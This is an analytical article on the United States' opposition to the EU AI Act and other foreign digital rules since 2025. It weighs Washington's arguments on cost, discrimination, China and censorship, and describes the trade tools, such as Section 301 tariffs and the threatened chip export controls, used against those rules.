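# United States opposition to foreign AI regulation and its effect on international AI safety cooperation

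## Which AI rules and which safety bodies are at issue?

Governments address the risks of artificial intelligence partly through laws binding on companies and partly through technical bodies that test AI models and share their findings. Since January 2025, the United States has opposed many of other governments' AI laws, especially the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It has also remained a member of an international group of these technical bodies, which includes the EU.

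In April 2025, news outlets reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the European Commission about a draft code of practice. The code sets out how companies that make advanced AI models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that several European governments also received the letter, and that a Commission spokesman confirmed its arrival. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a démarche, a formal diplomatic request, to pause the Act's implementation or at least revise the code. Washington wanted the code to be more flexible, less prescriptive and more protective of trade secrets. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the pause was to last until the EU had dealt with the American objections. The letter is not public,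 and accounts of it differ in emphasis. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) focused on the complaint that the code was excessively burdensome and on an American offer to make technology experts available to EU officials.

At the time, the United States and the EU both belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten public bodies formed in 2024 and renamed in December 2025. So the US government was asking the Commission to suspend the EU's AI law while American and European specialists worked together on how to test the kind of model the law covers.

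### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules apply to particular uses of AI and are stricter for uses that could do more harm. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level, high-risk uses, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in transport or surgery. Providers of these systems will have to assess risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight before selling them. Chatbots and image generators face lighter transparency rules. Users must be told that they are dealing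 with a machine, and providers must make AI-generated content identifiable. The Act adds no rules for the remaining systems, such as spam filters and video games. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU fall into this last group.

Classifying AI by its use works for a program with one purpose, such as ranking CVs, but works poorly for the large models behind today's chatbots. These can write software, summarise a medical record or draft a contract, and other firms build products on them. The Act therefore has a separate part for general-purpose AI models, listed as Chapter V in KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational-safety commission. Every provider of such a model has transparency and copyright duties, including publishing a summary of the training data. If a model may carry "systemic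 risk" because it is very capable or very widely used, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. These heavier duties fall mainly on the makers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

Independent experts drew up this chapter's code of practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is voluntary and has little formal weight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, notes in its preamble that following such a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonised standard does. But Volpicelli and colleagues pointed out that companies that stay outside the code may face closer scrutiny from regulators. The code also turns the Act's general duties into specific tasks for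 laboratories. Both points help explain why a voluntary document drew a diplomatic protest.

The code is backed by fines under the Act, which can reach 7 per cent of a company's annual sales, or 3 per cent for developers of advanced models. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the percentage is taken from worldwide turnover in the previous year, and a fixed sum applies instead if it is higher.

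The EU AI Act's *Article 2*, as amended and published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. It also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their systems' output in the EU. A Californian firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a client in Munich is therefore covered even if it has no European office. The Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, systems and models that serve only scientific research, and research and testing before a product reaches the market. It also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they fall under the bans, the high-risk rules or the transparency rules.

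Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, a critique from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act's reach beyond Europe puts much of its cost on American firms, because they are the leading suppliers of models and systems to the EU. American officials often call European digital rules "extraterritorial" because of this reach. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French institute Ifri, finds the word odd for rules that concern business in Europe and the data of European users. The text of the AI Act supports Velliet, since a company that keeps its products and their output out of Europe has no obligations under it. The Act does, however, influence some companies it doesn't bind. Nearly half the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to research reported in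 Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), though citing the Act does not mean they comply with it.

The rules apply in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes of July 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; provisions on AI literacy |
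| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; EU governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans and of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and border control |
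| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an EU package that amends several digital laws, postponed them. Its preamble says officially that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that companies would have faced higher costs without them. American pressure may also have contributed. The same package tightened regulation in some ways, by adding the ban on sexual deepfakes and strengthening the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

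The Omnibus did not change the start date of the chapter on general-purpose AI. As of December 2026, developers of frontier models therefore already have enforceable duties in Europe, while makers of recruitment software have another year before theirs apply. The AI Office can demand technical documentation, evaluate models, require corrective measures and issue fines. Enforcement is at an early stage. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information on 1 September 2026, asking more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

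### AI laws and platform laws

South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026. It imposes duties on providers of generative AI and "high-impact" AI, and it too can apply to foreign suppliers. Both the Korean law and the EU's AI Act apply to companies because of the AI they make or use.

The same American complaints often cite two other European laws, both about online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms handle illegal content and requires them to be open about their moderation. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law, limits how the largest platforms may combine personal data and favour their own services. Velliet lists both among Washington's targets, along with the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation, cloud security rules and national digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue of large digital firms.

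Trade vocabulary makes it easy to group these rules together. A non-tariff barrier is a rule or practice, other than a customs duty, that makes it harder for foreign firms to sell in a market. The term applies regardless of a rule's purpose, so laws on hate speech, app stores and dangerous AI models can all appear on one list. It also applies whether or not a government meant to shut foreigners out. Velliet argues that the size thresholds in the DSA, the DMA and the digital taxes catch mainly American companies because those companies dominate the market, not because they are American. That distinction may not matter to a trade negotiator, since American firms bear the cost either way.

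In April 2025, the dispute over the EU's AI code overlapped with disputes over its other technology rules. The same week that news of the letter on the AI code came out, the EU fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the DMA, and a spokesman for the White House's National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion". A few months earlier, at Davos, President Trump had described the EU's technology rules as a whole as "a form of taxation". Volpicelli and colleagues quoted that phrase in their report on the AI letter.

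The distinction matters for AI safety because the most prominent American charge, censorship, concerns the DSA. Velliet examined posts on X in which American lawmakers and officials criticised European rules between January 2025 and February 2026, and found that more than 60 per cent raised censorship or free speech. Public posts show what politicians choose to stress, and diplomats may make different requests in private. Still, much of the quarrel over "European tech regulation" has little to do with whether powerful models should be tested before release.

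In a few cases, an American complaint about the DSA can now also be a complaint about the regulation of AI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that it is the first standalone AI service to come under the Commission's direct supervision in this way. The designation was based on size. The law firm Slaughter and May gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or is one itself, the European Union's amending regulation now makes the Commission the supervisor under both the DSA and the AI Act, and the risk assessment that the DSA already requires becomes the starting point.

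### Bodies that test and bodies that regulate

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, replaced the US AI Safety Institute.

Much of the work of such bodies is pre-deployment testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. The testers may try to get the model to carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon, measure how far it gets, and report to the developer. The developer can then add safeguards or delay the release. A typical institute cannot require either step, and it depends on the developer for access to the model.

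The AI Office may evaluate a model much as an institute would, but because it is a regulator, a bad result can lead to an order or a fine. The European Commission plans to add capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, and expects it to be running by 2027. The AI Office also represents the EU in the Network, alongside bodies that mostly work by consent.

This difference lets Washington hold both its positions without plain contradiction. Specialists from two countries can agree on how to measure a model's skill at finding software flaws while disagreeing entirely on what the law should require of a model that has the skill. But testing and regulation affect each other. Companies may be less open with testers if they expect the results to reach a regulator, but if they have no regulator to fear, they may see less reason to let testers in at all. The EU's technology commissioner,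 Henna Virkkunen, treats testing and law as parts of one effort. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she promised in autumn 2026 to keep enforcing the EU's rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. In the same speech, she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

### American objections before and after January 2025

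US opposition to European digital rules is much older than the AI Act. Velliet traces it to the Clinton administration, which campaigned for light regulation of technology and online commerce in the early days of the internet, both in bilateral talks and in international bodies. Later administrations largely kept this position. In 2015, Barack Obama defended Google and Facebook, which the European Commission was then investigating, and said Europe's response was sometimes a cover for protectionism. Joe Biden's administration wanted tighter control of large platforms at home but still tried to slow and weaken the European reforms.

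The dispute predates Donald Trump, and a different president would probably not end it. Earlier US administrations complained of protectionism and discrimination against American companies. Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has repeated those complaints, but it puts censorship first and openly questions whether the EU is a legitimate democratic authority. It has also used tools that its predecessors did not use in this dispute. According to Velliet, these include threats of tariffs, export controls and restricted access to the American market, as well as support for European politicians and groups that oppose the rules. In December 2025 the State Department announced entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and on four people from organisations that campaign against disinformation and online hate.

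The AI Act's first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, thirteen days after Trump's second inauguration, and every later stage has also taken effect during that term.

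## Why does Washington object to foreign AI rules?

On 11 February 2025, nine days after the AI Act's first bans took effect, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first summit in the series had been about safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the shift from safety to opportunity in a commentary titled *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

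The speech contained most of the American case against foreign AI rules, and officials and business groups have since added figures and legal detail. The case rests on five arguments: that the rules slow innovation, discriminate against American firms, let foreigners govern American products, help China, and enable censorship. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### Cost and innovation

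Vance argued mainly on economic grounds, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, because it would deter innovators from taking risks. *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes him attributing America's lead to its open regulatory environment.

Vance also argued that regulation protects large companies. According to the transcript in TIME's *JD Vance Rails Against ‘Excessive’ AI Regulation at Paris Summit*, he said that the loudest demands for regulation often come from firms that already have an advantage, and that governments should ask whom such rules benefit. Large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than start-ups can.

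The White House made the economic argument official policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It wrote that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). It applied this to states as well as the federal government, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds.

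The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members range from small firms to the global corporations that the AI Act binds, made a more detailed objection. Heather (2025), its senior vice president for international regulation, testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather argued that the AI Act duplicated EU laws that already applied to AI, including those on consumer protection, product liability, medical devices, finance and cars. The draft code of practice then added more than a hundred pages, with demands for publication and outside testing that went beyond the Act. Heather contrasted this with American results. In 2024, private AI investment in the United States reached $109.1 billion, and American organisations produced 40 notable models to Europe's three.

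Those totals are weak evidence of the AI Act's effect, because none of its rules applied in 2024. Heather also puts private AI investment in the United Kingdom at $4.5 billion, a twenty-fourth of the American total, though the UK is outside the EU and has no general AI law. Most of the gap must have other causes. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, a report on a study tour of Paris and Brussels by American state legislators, points to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the difficulty of keeping talent, and access to computing power and data. Still, many of the EU officials the legislators met wanted to reduce the regulatory burden, so the complaint about cost has support in Brussels too.

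Figures for the cost of the AI Act are scarce, and its critics often cite figures for other laws instead. Wooster (2026), *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a paper from the think tank ITIF, opens with the 590,000 engineering hours that Meta spent complying with the Digital Markets Act, equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year. That figure comes from a factsheet by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. Wooster names the law correctly, but in a paper about AI competitiveness, a reader could easily think the hours were spent complying with AI regulation. The paper also mentions $6.7 billion that the EU took from American technology companies in 2024, which cannot include any fines under the AI Act. It doesn't estimate the cost of complying with the AI Act.

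American officials accept some AI regulation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the next summit, in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that policies that safeguard the public interest are necessary for earning public trust, and he wanted governments to update existing rules for particular sectors and uses. The Action Plan also lists a lack of clear governance and risk-mitigation standards among the reasons why American organisations adopt AI slowly. The disagreement is therefore about whether to add a general AI law to sectoral ones, and on that question Heather's point about duplication is a stronger argument than the investment totals.

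### What one American developer would owe

To judge the burden of the EU's AI Act, suppose an American developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells access to a general-purpose model in the EU. It trained the model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level above which the Act presumes "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats this threshold as a proxy for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

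The company then has three sets of duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes them, and a checklist from the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), gives more detail.

| Reason for the duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It provides a general-purpose model | Write technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; cooperate with the authorities |
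| It is established outside the EU | Appoint an authorised representative in the EU |
| Its model carries systemic risk | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor and report serious incidents; maintain adequate cybersecurity |

The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must document these tests, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

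For a breach of these duties, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, the company could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if the company gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to the model for an evaluation.

Before fining the company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

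Nagrath and Wooster, both writing for ITIF, correctly put the Act's maximum fine at 7 per cent of turnover, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows that this maximum applies only to banned practices, such as social scoring. The hypothetical company would risk €1.4 billion if it sold a social scoring system, but less than half as much for poor documentation or inadequate testing of its model.

Nagrath's objection to basing fines on total turnover holds at either percentage. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. Three per cent of its total revenue is about $8.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of its worldwide AI revenue. The EU uses total turnover because a fine based on one product's revenue might be too small to deter a very large company. A diversified German company's fine would be calculated the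 same way.

### Discrimination against American firms

Vance told the summit that the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He added that America "cannot and will not accept that" (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*). Heather went further, suggesting that European talk of "digital sovereignty" was a pretext for market barriers against foreign firms.

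A law can discriminate by treating foreigners differently in its text or by using neutral criteria that happen to burden them most. The AI Act does little of the first. It covers providers wherever they are based, and the one extra duty for a foreign model developer is to appoint a representative in the EU. The heaviest duties for models depend on computing power and capability. The special support set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) depends on company size, and goes to small and medium-sized firms and to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

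The American case is better on the second kind. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers worldwide, seven of them American and one European, have probably trained models above the computing threshold. American chatbots also receive more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. If a law puts its strictest duties on the most powerful models, those duties will fall mostly on American companies.

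But the threshold also applies to developers outside the United States. Four of the 12 developers above it are neither American nor European, and any of them that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties as OpenAI or Google. The one European developer, almost certainly Mistral of Paris, is not exempt. American firms make up 58 per cent of the developers above the threshold, far less than their share of European chatbot traffic. A legislator who wanted to burden only American firms could have chosen a more effective criterion, such as the number of European users.

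Nagrath's evidence on high-risk systems is weaker. Nagrath claims that these are largely American-built because Palantir has contracts with several European police forces, European health care depends on American technology firms, and an industry report found that 65 per cent of 20 leading health-care AI suppliers had American headquarters. The other seven suppliers were based elsewhere, and a list of leading companies does not show who sells most of the systems. The high-risk rules will also cover AI inside lifts, toys and other products that European manufacturers make.

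According to Wooster, American companies have paid 83 per cent of all fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the Commission named five American companies and one Chinese service under the Digital Markets Act. This helps explain why Washington expects the AI Act to fall mostly on American companies too. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether Washington is right.

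Two of the American complaints are also in tension. Vance objected that regulation favours large incumbents over small competitors, while Heather objected that the draft code's lighter requirements for small firms might be meant to help European companies at American expense. It is hard to see how the EU could satisfy both, since the obvious way to protect start-ups from compliance costs is to reduce the requirements they face.

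### Rules made abroad for models used everywhere

A developer usually trains one frontier model and sells it in many countries. If the EU requires certain tests and safeguards for that model, they may shape the product for people in Texas or India, who have no vote in the EU. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires a provider to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which for an American company takes place mostly in the United States.

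Heather added three practical complaints. The Act has no way to recognise another country's AI law as equivalent, so a company gets no credit for meeting a comparable standard at home. The draft code would have made companies disclose details of their models' architecture and size to the AI Office and to business customers, which could expose trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. Her third complaint was that other governments copy EU law, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". She saw European influence in bills in Canada and Brazil, and in Colorado's requirement for annual impact assessments.

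The White House also objects to how international organisations approach AI. Its Action Plan lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. The White House complained that too many of these efforts called for burdensome regulation, called for vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It instructed the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. Kratsios put the position more bluntly in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

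The Chamber and the White House wanted slightly different things. Heather criticized the draft code partly for diverging from the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and praised the G7 code as an internationally agreed approach. Two months later, the White House included the G7 in its list and complained about codes of conduct in general.

Rejecting global governance is also different from rejecting the AI Act, the EU's law for its own market. In the same speech, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and hoped that countries would adopt "sovereign policies" within their borders. A European official could quote both phrases in defence of the Act. Washington would have to answer that the Act has effects outside the EU, though it places no duties on a company that keeps its products and their output out of the EU.

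The United States also regulates activity beyond its borders when its interests are at stake. In the Action Plan, the White House urged allies to follow American export controls on AI technology and proposed using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs against those that did not. That rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. So Washington can hardly be objecting to extraterritorial rules as such.

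The practical objection that European requirements can affect users elsewhere still holds, because few companies would want to maintain a separate model for Europe or give up the European market. Recognising equivalent laws and ensuring strong security at the AI Office would ease this problem and improve the Act without repealing it.

### Competition with China

According to Nagrath, the Act costs Chinese firms little because they have few European users. Chinese chatbots have 0.03 per cent of the European market. Among German companies that use AI, 2 per cent rely on the Chinese model DeepSeek and 1 per cent on Qwen, while more than 76 per cent rely on American models. Chinese developers can therefore spend money on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, while their American rivals pay for compliance in Europe. Wooster adds that China is catching up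 fast, citing a RAND study which found that the Chinese share of the global market for language models rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

The argument is right that a cost imposed on only one competitor does some harm, but even the maximum fine would be small compared with what the largest companies plan to spend. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, an average of about $175 billion each. The maximum fine for a company of Microsoft's size would be $8.5 billion, about a twentieth of that average, and the company would pay it only after a serious breach. Ordinary compliance costs might matter more over time, but nobody in this debate has estimated them convincingly.

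The rise after R1 doesn't support the argument either. At the time, the first bans were the only major AI Act rules in effect, and Wooster notes that the largest gains were in developing countries, where the Act does not apply. DeepSeek had produced a competitive model at lower cost, which is enough to explain the rise.

Wooster also writes that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. This overlooks censorship, since building a model that satisfies party censors is also a regulatory burden, though it serves a very different purpose. The White House took this censorship seriously enough to have CAISI, the American testing body, study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

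Velliet notes that American technology companies have used the Chinese threat since the late 2010s to argue against regulation of their data collection and market power. Trump made a similar argument in July 2025 against requiring AI companies to pay royalties, saying the United States had to play by the same rules as China to win. This argument could be used against almost any law that costs American companies money, which is a reason to ask for evidence each time.

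### Censorship

In Paris, Vance criticised the Digital Services Act, saying that protecting a child from a predator online was quite different from preventing an adult from "accessing an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". The other European law he singled out was the GDPR, according to *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation*, a sympathetic report in The European Conservative. But he also warned of AI falling under the control of "massive players" that would use it to censor people or control their thoughts.

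The concern could also apply to the AI Act. Many people now get information from chatbots, so whoever regulates chatbots has some influence over what people learn. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". A regulator with strong views about misinformation could interpret those words broadly and press a company to change its model's answers on elections or immigration. The company might comply even without a formal order.

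However, the duties listed above cover documentation, copyright, testing, incidents and security, and none of them requires a developer to suppress an opinion. Even under the Digital Services Act, the EU's July 2024 findings against the platform X were about transparency and accountability, according to CBS News. The broad definition is still a real weakness, and now that ChatGPT is designated under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has a second set of powers over that one chatbot. So far misuse is only a possibility, but American critics usually treat it as something that has already happened.

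The White House is also concerned with what AI models say. Its Action Plan proposed that federal agencies buy language models only from companies whose products are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". It also ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A purchasing condition is milder than a law because developers can decline the contract. But officials must still decide which answers count as objective, which is close to the power Vance feared European authorities would have.

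### American dissent

Many American politicians want more AI regulation than the White House does. Heather complained that legislators in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia had introduced AI rules that echoed the EU's, and in December 2025 the White House prepared an executive order to override some state AI laws. That month, a Republican legislator from Utah and Democratic legislators from Virginia and Massachusetts visited Europe in a German Marshall Fund delegation and expressed interest in new AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Participants in the discussions identified child safety and bans on the most dangerous uses as the best areas for cooperation. The three legislators chose to join the trip and are not a representative sample, but Velliet also finds dissent among Republicans, including state resistance to federal deregulation.

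The companies are divided as well. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, while Meta refused. Those that signed did so partly because it may spare them closer scrutiny. Even so, several of the firms that Washington says it is defending agreed to follow a code that it had tried to stop in draft. Vance had already suggested a reason in Paris, when he said that incumbents like safety rules because the rules keep competitors out. That may be true of some of them, but it fits poorly with the claim that the same rules are an attack on America's leading companies.

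## How are tariffs and trade investigations used against foreign rules?

US trade law lets the government impose tariffs on a country's goods until that country changes a practice the government objects to. The goods don't have to be related to the practice, so a dispute over a digital tax can lead to a tariff on handbags. Since February 2025, the Trump administration has used or threatened to use this power against digital taxes, platform laws and supply-chain laws. Its main public threats did not name the AI Act, though some were broad enough to cover it.

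### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), led by Jamieson Greer, investigate a foreign practice and retaliate against it. USTR must normally act if the practice violates a trade agreement, but may choose whether to act if it is only "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce.

The second test is easy to meet. Under the Act, a practice can be unreasonable without violating anyone's legal rights, as long as it is otherwise unfair. Commerce includes services and investment as well as goods, as 冯 (2026) points out in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, a report for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Washington could therefore bring a case against an AI law that treats every developer alike, if it judged the law unfair to American developers.

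The table shows the legal steps alongside a 2026 case in which USTR accused dozens of economies of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. The opening dates come from the notice by USTR (2026).

| Step | What the law requires | The forced-labour case |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | An interested party files a petition and USTR decides within 45 days whether to accept it, or USTR opens a case itself | USTR opened it on 12 March |
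| Consultation and hearing | USTR asks the foreign government for talks, and normally invites public comments and holds a hearing | Comments by 15 April; hearings from 28 April |
| Finding | Usually within 12 months of opening; up to 18 months if a trade agreement is at issue | Announced by 23 July |
| Retaliation | Within 30 days of the finding, though USTR may delay it by up to 180 days | Tariffs from 24 July |
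| Expiry | After four years, unless an American industry that benefits asks for an extension | 2030 |

This case took 134 days from opening to tariffs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported in March that Greer had promised an "accelerated timeline" and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already expected tariffs to return to "their old rate". Bessent predicted the rate before the government had heard the evidence, which suggests that the investigation was mainly a legal way to impose a tariff the government had already chosen.

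Under Section 301, USTR can retaliate with duties, import restrictions, or fees and limits on foreign services, and it can target an industry outside the dispute. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom Feng (冯) interviewed, considers this the law's most damaging feature, because European exporters with no link to technology may face retaliation over how the EU regulates Google. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their own governments.

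Other countries have little legal protection against US tariffs. In 2020 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling never took effect.

When France introduced a 3 per cent tax on large digital companies' French revenue in 2019, the first Trump administration responded with a trade investigation. USTR opened the case in July and found in December that the tax discriminated against American firms. In July 2020 it announced a 25 per cent duty on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but it delayed and then suspended the duty, and no French exporter ever paid it. By the time it suspended the duty, USTR had opened similar cases against ten other jurisdictions. European governments agreed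 in 2021 to drop their taxes once a global tax agreement took effect, and the United States closed the cases. The global agreement has still not taken effect, and France has kept its tax, which raised €680 million in 2023, according to Velliet.

That result is a reason not to treat a new case as proof that a foreign law will change. But the United States lost very little by bringing the case, and could restart it.

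### The annual report on trade barriers

USTR may list a foreign rule in its National Trade Estimate long before it opens a case. It must send this report on barriers to American exports to the president and Congress by 31 March each year. USTR prepares the report with other agencies and American embassies, and asks the public for comments (USTR, 2026). Many of the comments come from industry. The Consumer Technology Association, which lobbies for electronics and technology firms, asked the government to prevent or address barriers that included measures on artificial intelligence.

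A company's complaint can become an entry in the report and then a demand in trade talks, although the entry itself imposes no duty and starts no case. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, notes that President Trump held up the report and called it a "special book" when he announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025. It argues that Washington then used the tariffs to get countries to sign trade agreements aimed at many of the policies in the report. USTR describes the sequence similarly but approves of it, and its announcement of the 2026 edition credits the new agreements with removing long-standing barriers.

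Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* that the report has for years covered more than policies that openly discriminate against American exports. The group calls this "a value judgment" about which public policies matter. The objection has some force for AI laws, because most of their duties apply to both domestic and foreign developers.

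The clearest AI complaint in the 2026 edition is a more traditional dispute over who may sell to the South Korean government, and it would exist even if the country had never passed its AI Basic Act. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, the chapter on South Korea grew by three pages to ten, with a new section on public purchases of AI infrastructure. USTR complained that Korea was shutting American companies out of these purchases, citing the Korean science ministry's May 2025 tender for advanced graphics processors, which run AI models. It also objected to Korea's security certification rules.

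The titles of the formal cases don't mention AI laws either. In spring 2026, USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* listed a case against Brazil over digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, deforestation and other matters. It also listed a petition about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer with an American parent company.

### The threats of 2025

On 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum against the "overseas extortion" of American companies, as its title put it. The memorandum directed USTR to decide whether to reopen its investigations into digital services taxes in countries such as France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and directed officials to look for European and British practices that might lead American companies to restrict speech. It did not name any AI law. More than a year later, Velliet still found it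 unclear whether USTR would reopen the tax investigations.

Canada gave way sooner. In June 2025 it dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The EU negotiated with the United States and in July 2025 accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports there. On 21 August the two sides published the terms in a joint statement, in which they promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which telecoms companies would have charged large content providers for carrying their traffic, and both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Its main reference to AI is the EU's stated intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

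The word "unjustified" let both governments sign without agreeing on which laws it covered. Washington could read it as covering the EU's platform laws, while the Commission, which considers those laws justified, could say it had promised nothing about them.

The disagreement surfaced within four days. On 25 August Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips against countries that, in words quoted by Velliet, "attack our incredible American tech companies". His specific targets were digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulation, but he also referred generally to digital rules, which could include the AI Act. DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure* reports that the Commission's chief spokesperson called the warning "extraordinary and unexpected".

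The threat to restrict chip exports matters more for AI than the tariffs do. A tariff makes European exports more expensive in America, but European AI developers sell few goods there. An export restriction would deprive them of the advanced Nvidia and AMD processors they use to train and run their models. Velliet adds that the Department of Commerce has considered worldwide controls that could require European buyers to get American approval for such chips. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Nvidia and AMD, and would block purchases the EU had just said it intended to make. That makes a complete cut-off unlikely, though slow or uncertain licensing could do some of the same damage.

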